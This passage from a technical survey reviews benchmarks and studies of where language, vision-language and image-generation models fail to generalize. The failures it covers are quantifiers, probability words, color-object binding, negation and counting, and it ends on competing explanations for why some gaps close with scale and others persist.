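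### "Few" and "most"

Quantifiers raise a similar problem, because "few" can reverse a familiar association. In *Rarely a problem?* (2023), James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested 22 language models on 960 sentences from experiments on human reading. They compared typical endings, as in "few children like toys", with atypical ones. They reasoned that a model that understands "few" should assign the atypical ending a higher probability. All the models did poorly, and larger ones generally did worse.

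In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023), Akshat Gupta argued that this result came from an inappropriate test. A model may prefer "toys" because children and toys often appear together, even if "few" makes the word less likely. The invented probabilities below show how a model can seem to get worse on one measure and better on another.

| Sentence | Small model's probability for the last word | Large model's probability for the last word |
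|---|---|---|
| Most children like toys | 4% | 20% |
| Few children like toys | 3% | 8% |
| Few children like taxes | 2% | 0.5% |

After "few", both models still assign a higher probability to "toys" than to "taxes", and the gap is much wider in the large model. Replacing "most" with "few" cuts the probability of "toys" by a quarter in the small model and by 60% in the large one, so the large model responds more to the quantifier, but it has also learned a stronger association between children and toys. As in the NeQA example, the models learn the fact before they learn the effect of the word that changes it.

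Gupta tested how language models of up to 175 billion parameters handle quantifiers like "few" and "most". He found that larger models were better at distinguishing the two, though still not good at it, but were worse at understanding "most" itself.

Gupta's objection is a good reason not to treat the first result as a failure of comprehension. Next-word probabilities reflect what people write, and people rarely write that few children like taxes, even though it is true. But Gupta's measure is also limited, because a model can respond to "few" without being able to infer what follows from it. Testing that ability requires questions about inference.

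### Words for probability

Words for probability behave much like quantifiers over possible outcomes. "Might" resembles "some", "probably" resembles "most" and "certain" resembles "all". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with these words. For example, if Ana will probably come, then she might come, but it does not follow that she will certainly come.

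One study tested language models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions and calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. The lower of the two is the model's competence floor. A model that always answers yes has a floor of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%. Only nine models exceeded 50%, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%.

These figures understate what the best models can do, because part of the answer key is doubtful. Knowing that Ana might come doesn't tell you whether she probably will, so the question "Is it false that Ana will probably come?" has no definite answer, yet the key lists "yes". Gemma 4 31B scored 98% on both valid and invalid inferences when the questions were not negated, but 37% on negated questions about invalid inferences, where this problem arises.

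Asking whether drawing the conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoids the problem. On questions worded this way, Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 63%.

The form of the negation also strongly affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the second form is ambiguous, because in everyday English "Is it not correct that she will come?" usually invites agreement. Reversing the answer key to fit that reading raises Sonnet's score on the second form to 82.5%, so the model was probably answering the question as most people would understand it.

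Another apparent failure is also reasonable in practice. If two things are each probable, it doesn't follow that both will probably happen. Sonnet rejected this faulty inference 96% of the time when it concerned two people going to the same party, but only 56% of the time when it concerned one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so if the presentation is probable, doing both is probable too.

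Many smaller models do fail, however. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to almost every question and rejected only 3% of invalid inferences when the questions were not negated. Even when the floor is calculated from those simpler questions alone, only 10 of the 29 models exceed 50%. Overall accuracy generally rose with size, from 59% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 82% in the largest.

### Whether the gap closes late

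A late-closing gap stays wide or widens as models grow, and closes only in the most capable ones. NeQA began to follow this pattern with PaLM. Writing out the reasoning made accuracy rise steadily with model size on four prize tasks, including NeQA. Given a worked example but no reasoning, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

This fits the two-ability explanation. A model that first writes "a hammer is a tool" can use that sentence to rule out "tool", so it doesn't have to suppress a fact and find an alternative in the same pass. The worked example may also have helped by showing the model how to treat "not".

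The newer studies don't settle whether written reasoning removes the failure. Hasan and colleagues turned chain of thought off wherever they could and used the lowest reasoning setting for gpt-oss. Yoon and colleagues' results for the closed models can't show the effect of reasoning either, because the reasoning settings are unknown. The most direct test would be to give the same model Yoon and colleagues' paired questions with reasoning on and off, and compare its answers with people's.

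"Late-closing" reasonably describes the gap on explicit questions about whether a conclusion follows, since the best models now answer most of them correctly even without written reasoning. The label is premature for open questions that ask for anything except the obvious answer. Larger Gemma 3 models give the obvious answer less often, but Claude Sonnet 5 still gave it in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The tests of "few" and "most" measured word probabilities in models from 2023 and earlier, so they can't show whether the gap has closed since.

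## Word order and attribute binding in CLIP-style models

"A red tin and a blue bottle" and "a blue tin and a red bottle" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Telling them apart requires binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object. Dual encoders such as CLIP are bad at this. They often treat a caption as a bag of words, so swapping the two colors hardly changes their score for how well the caption fits the picture. Larger encoders are better at recognizing objects and actions, but not at telling swapped colors apart.

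### Learning from matched pairs

A dual encoder uses one network to turn pictures into vectors and another to do the same for captions. The similarity s(x, y) between a picture x and a caption y is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Search takes little compute because a company can compute the vectors of a million pictures once, store them, and compare each new query with all of them using simple arithmetic.

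Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe the usual training method. Each batch contains m pictures with their captions. For each picture xᵢ, the loss includes the term

−log [exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, yⱼ)],

where the sum covers all m captions in the batch. The term gets smaller as the picture's own caption scores higher than the others. A similar term compares each caption with all the pictures.

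Training does little to make the model's scores depend on which color goes with which object, because the captions in a batch rarely differ only in that pairing. If a batch includes a photograph of a red tin and a blue bottle, and the other captions mention a dog on a beach, a wedding cake and a bus, the words "tin" and "bottle" are enough to pick the right caption. The model would have to use the pairing only if the batch also contained the caption "a blue tin and a red bottle".

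### Early tests and their shortcuts

Each item in Winoground, published in 2022 by Tristan Thrush and colleagues, has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The text score is the share of items on which a model picks the right caption for each picture. The image score is the share on which it picks the right picture for each caption, and the group score is the share on which it does both. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, CLIP scored 31.2% on text, 11.0% on image and 8.7% on group. Random scoring would give 25%, 25% and 16.7%.

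Winoground tests more than word order. Its creators searched a stock-photo library for pictures that fit each caption separately, so the two pictures may differ in setting, layout and style. Later analysis found that some items also require common sense or depend on small, out-of-focus objects.

In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced ARO, a larger benchmark for attributes, relations and word order that keeps the picture the same and rearranges the caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used the same approach with computer-generated scenes of two objects. CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 56% of the time for simple shapes, and 50% and 51% of the time for two sets of animal pictures.

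Rearranging captions can produce sentences like "the sandwich is eating the man", which a language model can reject without seeing the picture. According to *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 that text-only models could exploit such differences in the existing benchmarks. A high score on those tests does not prove that a model compared the caption with the picture. For their benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write more fluent wrong captions, which people then checked. CLIP is right on 62.7% of its swap items, compared with 50% for guessing.

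### One edit to the picture and the caption

SugarCrepe never changes the picture, so it can't test whether an encoder detects swapped colors in it. CompoSET, the 2026 benchmark by Delisle and Perona, edits both the picture and the caption. It has 80 generated but natural-looking scenes and 1,776 edited copies, each with one change, such as the color of a tin or the number of jars. The two pictures in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with about 97% in Winoground and similar tests.

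Each item produces four similarity scores, two for the correct picture-caption pairs and two for the wrong ones. An encoder passes if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the correct pairs rank in the top two in four of these, so random scoring has a 4/24, or 1 in 6, chance of passing.

None of the 22 dual encoders reached that level. Scores ranged from 4.4% for CLIP B/32 to 13.9% for the largest SigLIP-2 model. That SigLIP-2 model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, which uses the same scoring but pairs images that differ in much more than what is being tested.

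CompoSET also separates recognizing a color from binding it to an object. When an edit changed the color of one object, the encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of items. An encoder can pass these items by detecting that a color has appeared or disappeared. Color swaps remove that clue because both pictures and both captions contain both colors. On the swaps, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of items.

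Delisle and Perona take scores this far below chance to mean that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing. But the figure of 1 in 6 assumes that all orders of the four scores are equally likely, which need not hold for nearly identical pictures and captions. An encoder may simply give one caption a slightly higher score with both pictures, as in this invented example:

| Picture | "A red tin and a blue bottle" | "A blue tin and a red bottle" |
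|---|---|---|
| Red tin, blue bottle | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| Blue tin, red bottle | 0.309 | 0.301 |

Swapping the colors in the picture moves both scores in the right direction, but too little to overcome the general bias toward the red tin, so the encoder fails the item. CLIP B/32 has strong biases of this kind on What's Up, a test of spatial words. It chose "on" over "under" in 92.2% of the pictures where "on" was right, but chose "under" in only 22.3% of those where "under" was right. Scores near zero on CompoSET may therefore mean that encoders respond too weakly to binding rather than reversing it.

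Busy scenes also cause difficulties other than binding. Gandhi and colleagues compared long captions with sets of short ones that each described a single object, attribute or relation. Models did worse on the long captions, but having to combine everything explained only part of the decline. Models also got worse at each skill as the number of elements of that kind grew. For example, objects became harder to recognize as a caption mentioned more of them. CompoSET's scenes contain about 21 objects on average, which may lower its scores in general. But the number of objects can't easily explain the difference between changing one color and swapping two, because both kinds of edit use the same scenes.

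### What larger encoders gained

The models behind the rise from 4.4% to 13.9% differ in size, data and training method. Within a family, larger models score only slightly higher, rising from 4.4% to 5.0% for OpenAI's CLIP models and from 7.8% to 8.4% for those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. More data did not help in the one close comparison, where CLIP B/16 scored 8.4% after training on 400 million pairs and 7.8% after two billion.

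SigLIP-2 improved more, from 11.3% to 13.9%, though its two larger models also use higher-resolution images. The table shows its scores on five kinds of edit.

| Edit | SigLIP-2 B/16 | SigLIP-2 L/16 | SigLIP-2 SO400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different action | 21.1% | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Different object | 18.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| One color changed | 39.2% | 38.5% | 36.2% |
| Two colors swapped | 5.1% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
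| Different position | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The larger models are much better at recognizing actions and objects, but no better at handling swapped colors or positions. An overall score can therefore rise with model size even when attribute binding does not improve.

### What captions leave out

People who post a photo of a cat and a dog rarely write that the cat is to the left of the dog or that there is no parrot. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call these omissions reporting bias and argue that collecting more captions doesn't remove it, because people keep leaving out the same things.

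They searched LAION-2B captions for words about position, number, absence and time, then checked samples by hand to see how many really described these things in the picture. They also used multiple-choice questions to test OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP trained on LAION. The table compares a small model with a much larger one.

| Skill | Share of LAION-2B captions | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H/14 | Guessing |
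|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |

Kamath and colleagues fitted scaling curves to 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in model size, training set size and number of examples processed. More computation did not reduce errors on position or time. It reduced errors on negation very slightly, and the error rate stayed near 87%. Counting improved clearly, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation if the trend continued. This result may overstate the models' counting ability, because the test images came from LAION and the models may have trained on them.

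A ViT-B/32 model trained with captions translated from other languages did a little better on negation but worse on the other three skills.

Reporting bias can't fully explain the failures on swapped colors, however, because color words are common. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Training data usually lacks a second caption with the same colors on different objects.

People supply the missing information more often when asked. Kamath and colleagues had participants caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions, including the original ones from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, the share of captions containing negation rose from 2% under the COCO instructions to 52%. Descriptions of what came before or after rose from 2% to 44%, counting from 23% to 39%, and position from 8% to 14%.

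Training on such information helped in a small experiment with LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that generates text about pictures. Fine-tuning on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised its counting accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%, while fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7%. The difference of 3.7 points is about 19 questions out of 507. Kamath and colleagues did not have the resources to train a model from scratch on captions of this kind.

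### Captions with "no" and "not"

The models in the table do worse than guessing on negation because of how the test works. Each of the four options says that an object is "not" something, and three of the attributes do apply to the object. A model that recognizes attributes perfectly but ignores "not" would always choose one of those three wrong options and score zero. Language models that overlook "not" fall below chance in the same way.

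NegBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues, shows how the failure depends on the rest of the caption. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, give the results for OpenAI's CLIP B/32 on its four-option questions:

| Right answer | Invented example | COCO pictures | VOC2007 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | "A kitchen with a kettle" | 69.1% | 82.6% |
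| Some negation | "A kitchen with no toaster" | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Only negation | "There is no toaster" | 6.8% | 3.3% |

Negation lowers CLIP's accuracy less when the model searches a collection of pictures, probably because the rest of the caption still identifies the right one. CLIP ranked the right COCO picture first for 30.4% of the original captions and 25.0% of the captions with negation added.

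Some researchers retrain encoders on negated captions. Pokhrel and colleagues leave the encoders as they are and change how the score is calculated. A small text model finds the negated part of the caption. If anything else remains, such as "a kitchen", the encoder matches that to the picture, and the score is adjusted for evidence of a toaster. If the caption only says that there is no toaster, the score is

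2c − e,

where e is the evidence for a toaster and c is a reference level that separates weak evidence from strong. With c = 0.25, a picture with toaster evidence of 0.30 scores 0.20, and one with 0.20 scores 0.30.

The method raised the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B from 24.8% to 82.4% on the COCO questions and from 27.6% to 93.0% on VOC2007. The encoder could already detect the objects, but it had not learned negation. The best results depend on comparing the objects mentioned in all the answer options, and an ordinary search doesn't provide answer options. The method also mostly handles missing objects. For example, finding a bowl in the picture doesn't settle whether "a fruit not in a bowl" is right.

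### Three ways to improve binding

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing contrast. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced along with ARO, fine-tunes CLIP with hard negatives, which are captions in which software has swapped words or phrases. Adding these captions to the sum in the loss trains the model to score "a red tin and a blue bottle" higher than "a blue tin and a red bottle" when the first caption is correct.

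A model can learn to do this without understanding the caption better. SugarCrepe++, a 2024 extension of SugarCrepe, adds a second right caption in different words. For a dog chasing a cat, both "the dog is chasing a cat" and "the cat is being chased by a dog" must score higher than "the cat is chasing a dog". Peleg and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, CLIC:

| Model | SugarCrepe swaps | SugarCrepe++ swaps | Winoground group score |
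|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| NegCLIP | 76.5% | 56.4% | 8.0% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| CLIC | 72.6% | 61.5% | 10.7% |

DAC-LLM improved on SugarCrepe but did worse than CLIP on a test where correct captions could be worded differently. CLIC puts two unrelated pictures side by side and swaps a word between their captions to make a hard negative. It also trains on four correct captions for each combined picture, which may be why it does better on rewordings. NegCLIP's gains on SugarCrepe and the rewording test may be partly due to familiarity, because it trained on COCO, the source of their pictures. None of the four models reached chance on Winoground's group score.

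NegCLIP, which was trained with hard negatives in text, scored 7.0% on CompoSET, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's CLIP B/32. Most of this gain did not come from binding. NegCLIP passed 30.6% of items with one changed color, up from 20.4%, but only 3.2% of those with swapped colors, up from 2.2%. Delisle and Perona conclude that the benefit of hard negatives in text doesn't carry over to edited pictures, because CLIP B/16 trained on LAION-2B scored 7.8% without them, but CLIP B/32 is a fairer comparison.

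Better descriptions of the training pictures helped more. DreamLIP was trained on 30 million pictures with detailed captions written by a multimodal model, and each picture was matched with several short parts of its caption. It was the one exception on CompoSET's color swaps, passing 18.6% of items. The confidence interval runs from 14.3% to 22.9%, so DreamLIP may be no better than chance, but it still did far better than larger encoders trained on much more data. The improvement was narrow, since DreamLIP passed only 3.0% of items with swapped materials and 0.3% of those with swapped positions.

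The third remedy is to have a generative model process the picture and caption together. Delisle and Perona tested three such models on 200 CompoSET items, asking them to choose the better caption for each picture and the better picture for each caption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the best dual encoder's score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. With 200 items, Sonnet's score has a margin of error of about 7 points. Sonnet also generated the benchmark's captions, which may have given it an advantage. The scores are not directly comparable with those of dual encoders, because choosing between two options is a different task from calculating similarities.

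The generative approach also takes much more compute. The researchers asked four questions per item, each twice with the options reversed, because the models tended to favor an option based on its position. A search engine can't practically run a generative model on a million pictures for every query, but it could use a dual encoder to find the hundred closest pictures and have the generative model rank those. That would suit color swaps, since pictures with the right and wrong pairings get such similar scores that both would probably make the shortlist.

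### Whether one vector can preserve binding

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that a model comparing one vector per picture with one per caption can't represent both what a picture contains and which color belongs to which object. If so, making dual encoders larger will never solve attribute binding. The paper makes the same claim for spatial relations and negation.

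The proof starts with a picture of two objects, say a tin and a bottle. Its vector v should be close to the vectors for "tin" and "bottle" and far from those for all other objects, so they look for the unit vector v that maximizes

v · (tin + bottle − sum of all other objects).

They assume that the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out. The vectors for the other objects then sum to about −(tin + bottle), and the best v points in the direction of tin + bottle. If colors add up in the same way, a red tin and a blue bottle give tin + red + bottle + blue. Swapping the colors gives the same total, so the binding between color and object is lost.

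But a vector can be useful without being the best one by this measure. It only has to be closer to "tin" and "bottle" than to other objects, which leaves room for a small extra part that represents the pairing. Suppose this part is a tenth as long as the rest and points one way for a red tin and a blue bottle, and the opposite way when the colors are swapped. If picture and caption vectors use the same direction for it, a picture has a similarity of 1.00 with the right caption and 0.98 with the swapped one, which is enough to choose correctly.

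Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. They trained linear classifiers to read an object's color or other attribute from the vector of a two-object scene, then tested them on object-attribute combinations they had not seen. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for pictures and 99% to 100% for captions.

Such classifiers can find information that a model was never trained to represent. For comparison, the researchers trained encoders only to list the attributes present, not to connect them with objects. The classifiers still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, compared with about 12% for guessing among eight attributes. Part, but not all, of CLIP's high accuracy may therefore be incidental, especially for captions.

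The two encoders then seem to represent the pairing in different ways. In the example above, if the small part of the caption's vector is at right angles to that of the picture's vector, both captions have a similarity of 0.99 to the picture, so the scores don't show which caption is correct. A linear transformation of the caption vectors can align these small parts. Koishigarina and colleagues trained one on captions with swapped attributes, and it improved matching on ARO, SugarCrepe and COCO without changing the encoders.

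This is strong evidence against an absolute limit for scenes with two objects. A practical limit is still possible in busier scenes, where one vector has to represent many pairings. Even Jina-embeddings-v4, an encoder built on a generative model, scored only 8.5% on CompoSET with one vector per picture. Kang and colleagues avoid the limit by comparing every patch of the picture with every word of the caption and using a small network to turn the comparisons into a score. This improved results on several benchmarks, but a search engine would have to store many vectors per picture instead of one.

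The two explanations differ on whether scale could help. If one vector can't preserve binding, more parameters and data won't help until the scoring method changes. If the encoders' representations are only misaligned, a larger model could do better, but only with training that rewards the right pairing. Scaling up ordinary training would do little in either case, which fits SigLIP-2's flat scores on swapped colors.

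## Binding and counting in models that generate text or images

A vision-language model turns each picture into many vectors, rather than one as a dual encoder does, and its language model can use all of them when answering questions about the picture. Such models still attach colors and shapes to the wrong objects when many objects in a picture share features. Image generators make similar mistakes when drawing from text prompts.

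### Errors that grow with shared features

People make binding errors too. Someone who glimpses a green square and a red circle may report a red square. With enough time, people avoid this mistake by attending to objects one at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model behave like people without enough time to do this.

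In one task, the four models had to say whether a picture contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, so the models only had to detect green. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the picture contained both green and L shapes even without the target. All four models were perfect on the easy version regardless of the number of objects. On the hard version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Since adding objects caused no errors in the easy version, the number of objects can't be the only cause of the errors in the hard one.

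Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form one triplet, because one pair shares a color and another pair shares a shape. A model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. An object that shares its color with *a* others and its shape with *b* others is at the center of *a* × *b* triplets. With a fixed set of colors and shapes, doubling the number of objects roughly doubles both *a* and *b* for every object. The total number of triplets therefore grows about eightfold, which is one reason crowded scenes can become difficult so quickly.

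The models then described scenes of 8 to 15 objects and made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. DALL-E 3 and three other image generators showed the same pattern when they drew similar scenes of everyday objects, which people checked.

Both kinds of model counted up to five objects very accurately, but accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. People estimating a number at a glance reach their limit at about four to six objects. The vision-language models counted best when every object had its own color and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

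Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects, but the prompt may have contributed. They had the models describe the picture before giving a number. A description of varied objects lists them one by one, which makes them easy to count, whereas similar objects can be grouped as "several red circles", which leaves out the number.

### Attending to one object at a time

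*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models track objects by their position in the picture, regardless of what the objects are, and traced binding errors directly to failures of this mechanism.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents colored shapes with a separate code for each combination or with reusable parts for features such as "green" and "T". A green T and a green L would have partly similar codes if the model reused parts, but codes with nothing in common if each combination had its own. The similarities between the model's codes correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable parts and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes.

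When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. Representing objects with reusable parts lets a model represent combinations it has never seen, but it also makes objects in the same picture easier to confuse.

One remedy is to train a model to point by writing the coordinates of each object before answering. Molmo-7B, an open model trained this way, also moves its attention from object to object as it writes, although its training never rewarded this directly. To test whether this attention affects the answer, Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the model's attention for one object with its attention for an object later in the count. The model continued from the later object and skipped the ones in between.

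They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to point to objects by writing their coordinates. They report that this eliminated binding errors and helped the models handle counting and search tasks outside the training distribution. The coordinates work much like a chain of thought because they let the model handle one object at a time. None of these models is large, so they needed a procedure for these tasks rather than more parameters.

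Haputhanthri and colleagues call their result a proof of principle, and it does not show that current models use such a procedure unprompted. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision-language models as much worse than the brain at binding, especially when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. On CompoSET's edited scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than any dual encoder but still failed more than half of the items.

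### Pictures of unusual things

A model can also miscount when there are only a few objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo, and asked leading models to count the altered part. The models averaged 17% accuracy and often gave the usual number. Crowding can't easily explain miscounting four stripes. The error resembles carrying at ten in base 9, since in both cases the model gives the answer that would be right in the familiar version.

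Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, used this test to compare 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the training of their vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into vectors. Versions whose encoder more closely matched the language model in which things it represented as similar tended to miscount less. They also tended to do better on Winoground and two other tests of visual failures, but not on two tests of visual reasoning. All the encoders had the same architecture, so the vision encoder's training can matter even when its size stays the same. The result is a correlation, and Gideoni and colleagues did not show that improving the match in a given model would fix its errors.

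### Scoring generated pictures

People judged the generated pictures in Campbell and colleagues' study, but most tests of image generators use another model to judge them. For the prompt "a purple carrot and an orange cup", GenEval, introduced in 2023 by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, runs an object detector to find a carrot and a cup, then cuts out each object and uses CLIP to identify its color. The picture passes only if both objects are there and both colors are right. Identifying each object's color separately avoids CLIP's own weakness at matching colors to objects.

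T2I-CompBench, which Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced the same year, has a model answer a separate question about each phrase in the prompt, such as whether the picture shows a purple carrot. The picture's score is the product of the probabilities of "yes". If these are 0.9 for the carrot and 0.6 for the cup, the score is 0.54.

Scores on GenEval rose quickly. On prompts that give two objects different colors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 6% and the larger Stable Diffusion XL scored 23%, while Alibaba reported 77% for Qwen-Image in 2025. Their counting scores were 35%, 39% and 89%, respectively. The models also differ in their data and in how they process the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

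In *GenEval 2* (December 2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues found that the original GenEval's automatic scores had diverged from human judgment. The scores agreed well with people's ratings when GenEval came out, but its detector and color classifier stayed the same while the generators changed. For current models, the scores were off by as much as 17.7 percentage points. Human ratings indicated that the best generators had nearly mastered the original prompts.

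*GenEval 2* therefore uses prompts that combine more objects, attributes, numbers and relations, and checks each element separately. Accuracy on whole prompts falls as the number of elements grows. This would happen even if errors on the elements were independent, because a prompt counts as correct only if every element is correct. Only a steeper fall than independent errors would produce would suggest that the elements interfere with one another.

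### Failures that remain in larger models

Three studies from 2026 offer more direct evidence about which failures shrink with scale. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model to write questions that another would get wrong. The questions covered 1,000 ordinary photographs, and the training also rewarded variety. Without that reward, the questioner relied on a few templates, such as "How many", and the 3-billion-parameter target failed 67% of its valid questions, compared with 48% when variety was rewarded. Counting was evidently one of the target's easiest weaknesses to exploit.

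The table shows how often three models failed valid questions, overall and for four skills.

| Questions | Questioner | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3B | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| All | 7B | 51.3% | 54.3% | 39.0% |
| Which things are next to each other | 3B | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Small differences | 3B | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Picking out objects by their attributes | 7B | 61.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
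| Recognizing logos | 7B | 59.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that failures decline as the target model grows, but the clearest drop is between the 7B and 8B models, which are almost the same size. The 8B model is from a newer generation, Qwen3-VL, so better data or training probably explains most of that drop. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the larger model failed slightly less often with one questioner and slightly more often with the other.

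Of the skills in the table, picking out objects by their attributes is the closest to binding, and the newer model did no better at it than the 7B model. But the questioner adapted to each model, so the models were not asked identical questions. People also agreed with the automatic judge on only 75% of the answers they checked, so small differences are hard to interpret.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, compared far more models on the same questions. They tested 26 InternVL and Qwen models, whose language models had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They also varied the image size, which can change the number of visual tokens, the vectors that represent the picture. They modeled the error rate as

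L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and leave e, the error that neither kind of scaling would remove.

The estimated floor depended strongly on the skill:

| Skill | Average error floor |
|---|---|
| Reading text | about 0% |
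| Identifying objects | 4% |
| Spatial relations | 21% |
| Reasoning about the scene | 23% |
| Counting | 25% |
| Recognizing attributes | 43% |

These floors are extrapolations to models of unlimited size, and they don't measure binding directly. A question about the color of a distant car can be hard because the car covers only a few pixels, even with no other object to confuse it with.

Zhao and colleagues also followed each question across all the sizes in a model series. In 30.7% of these records, average accuracy stayed below 20%. For a question with up to five options, that is worse than guessing, which suggests that the models favored a particular wrong answer or that the answer key was wrong. In 32% of these low-accuracy records, the probability of the right answer still rose by more than five percentage points with scale. Under a stricter definition, which requires that the probability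 stay low and barely respond to scaling, only 9.5% of the records qualified. Some failures therefore persist with scale, but they may make up much less than a third of the records.

The third study, by Gideoni and colleagues, tested whether a model can combine visual and verbal knowledge that it learned separately. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on paired pictures and text that left out certain things, such as zebras and pizzas. Its vision encoder came from an image classifier that already recognized zebras, and its language model could say what a zebra is. Yet the combined model named the omitted things in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. It described one zebra as a giraffe with black and white stripes, so it had detected the stripes but used the name of an animal in its paired training data.

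A much smaller model, with 210 million parameters, named the omitted things only 1.2% of the time, so size may help. But the large model's advantage may come partly from learning more from a few examples that slipped through the filter. In an early run, about 20 pairs that spelled toothbrush as two words were enough to make it recognize toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter cut the large model's accuracy on omitted things by about half.

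### Which errors have closed

Image generators have largely stopped making simple binding errors. Newer models usually give two ordinary objects the right colors. Human ratings suggest that GenEval's automatic scores understate how well the best models follow such prompts. Vision-language models could already find, count and describe small sets of objects in 2024.

Errors return when many objects share features, when a prompt combines many elements, or when a picture contradicts what is usual. The evidence on crowded scenes is the most dated, because the limit of about five objects comes from models released by 2024. Even small models can exceed that limit in some tasks by pointing to objects, so newer models that list or inspect objects one by one may already count well beyond five. In unusual pictures, however, a model can go through stripes one by one and still report the usual number.

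## Why some gaps close and others persist

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score on long multiplication from 14% to 98%. But GPT-4 got only 39% of base-9 additions right, even when prompted to reason step by step. An explanation of generalization failures has to account for both results. Most attribute the failures to one of five causes: the training data, the training objective, the number of steps in a forward pass, access to stored knowledge, or the test itself.

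### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation is worth testing only if some result could show that it is wrong.

- Exposure: training included too few examples in which the needed parts occur together. This is wrong if a model fails despite many such examples, or succeeds without any.
- Objective: learning the ability would not lower the training loss, so training never favors it. This is wrong if the gap closes while the objective and the kind of data stay the same.
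- Serial steps: the answer takes more steps in a row than one forward pass can carry out. This is wrong if the model still fails when it writes the steps out, or if a network with the same number of layers learns to succeed without writing them.
- Access: the model has stored the information, but the question doesn't trigger its recall. This is wrong if the model fails with the information in the prompt, or recalls it and still answers incorrectly.
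- Measurement: the test makes the gap look larger or smaller than it is. This is wrong if the gap stays the same on a corrected test.

The table shows what the first four predict when developers change a model. Measurement predicts that only changes to the test matter.
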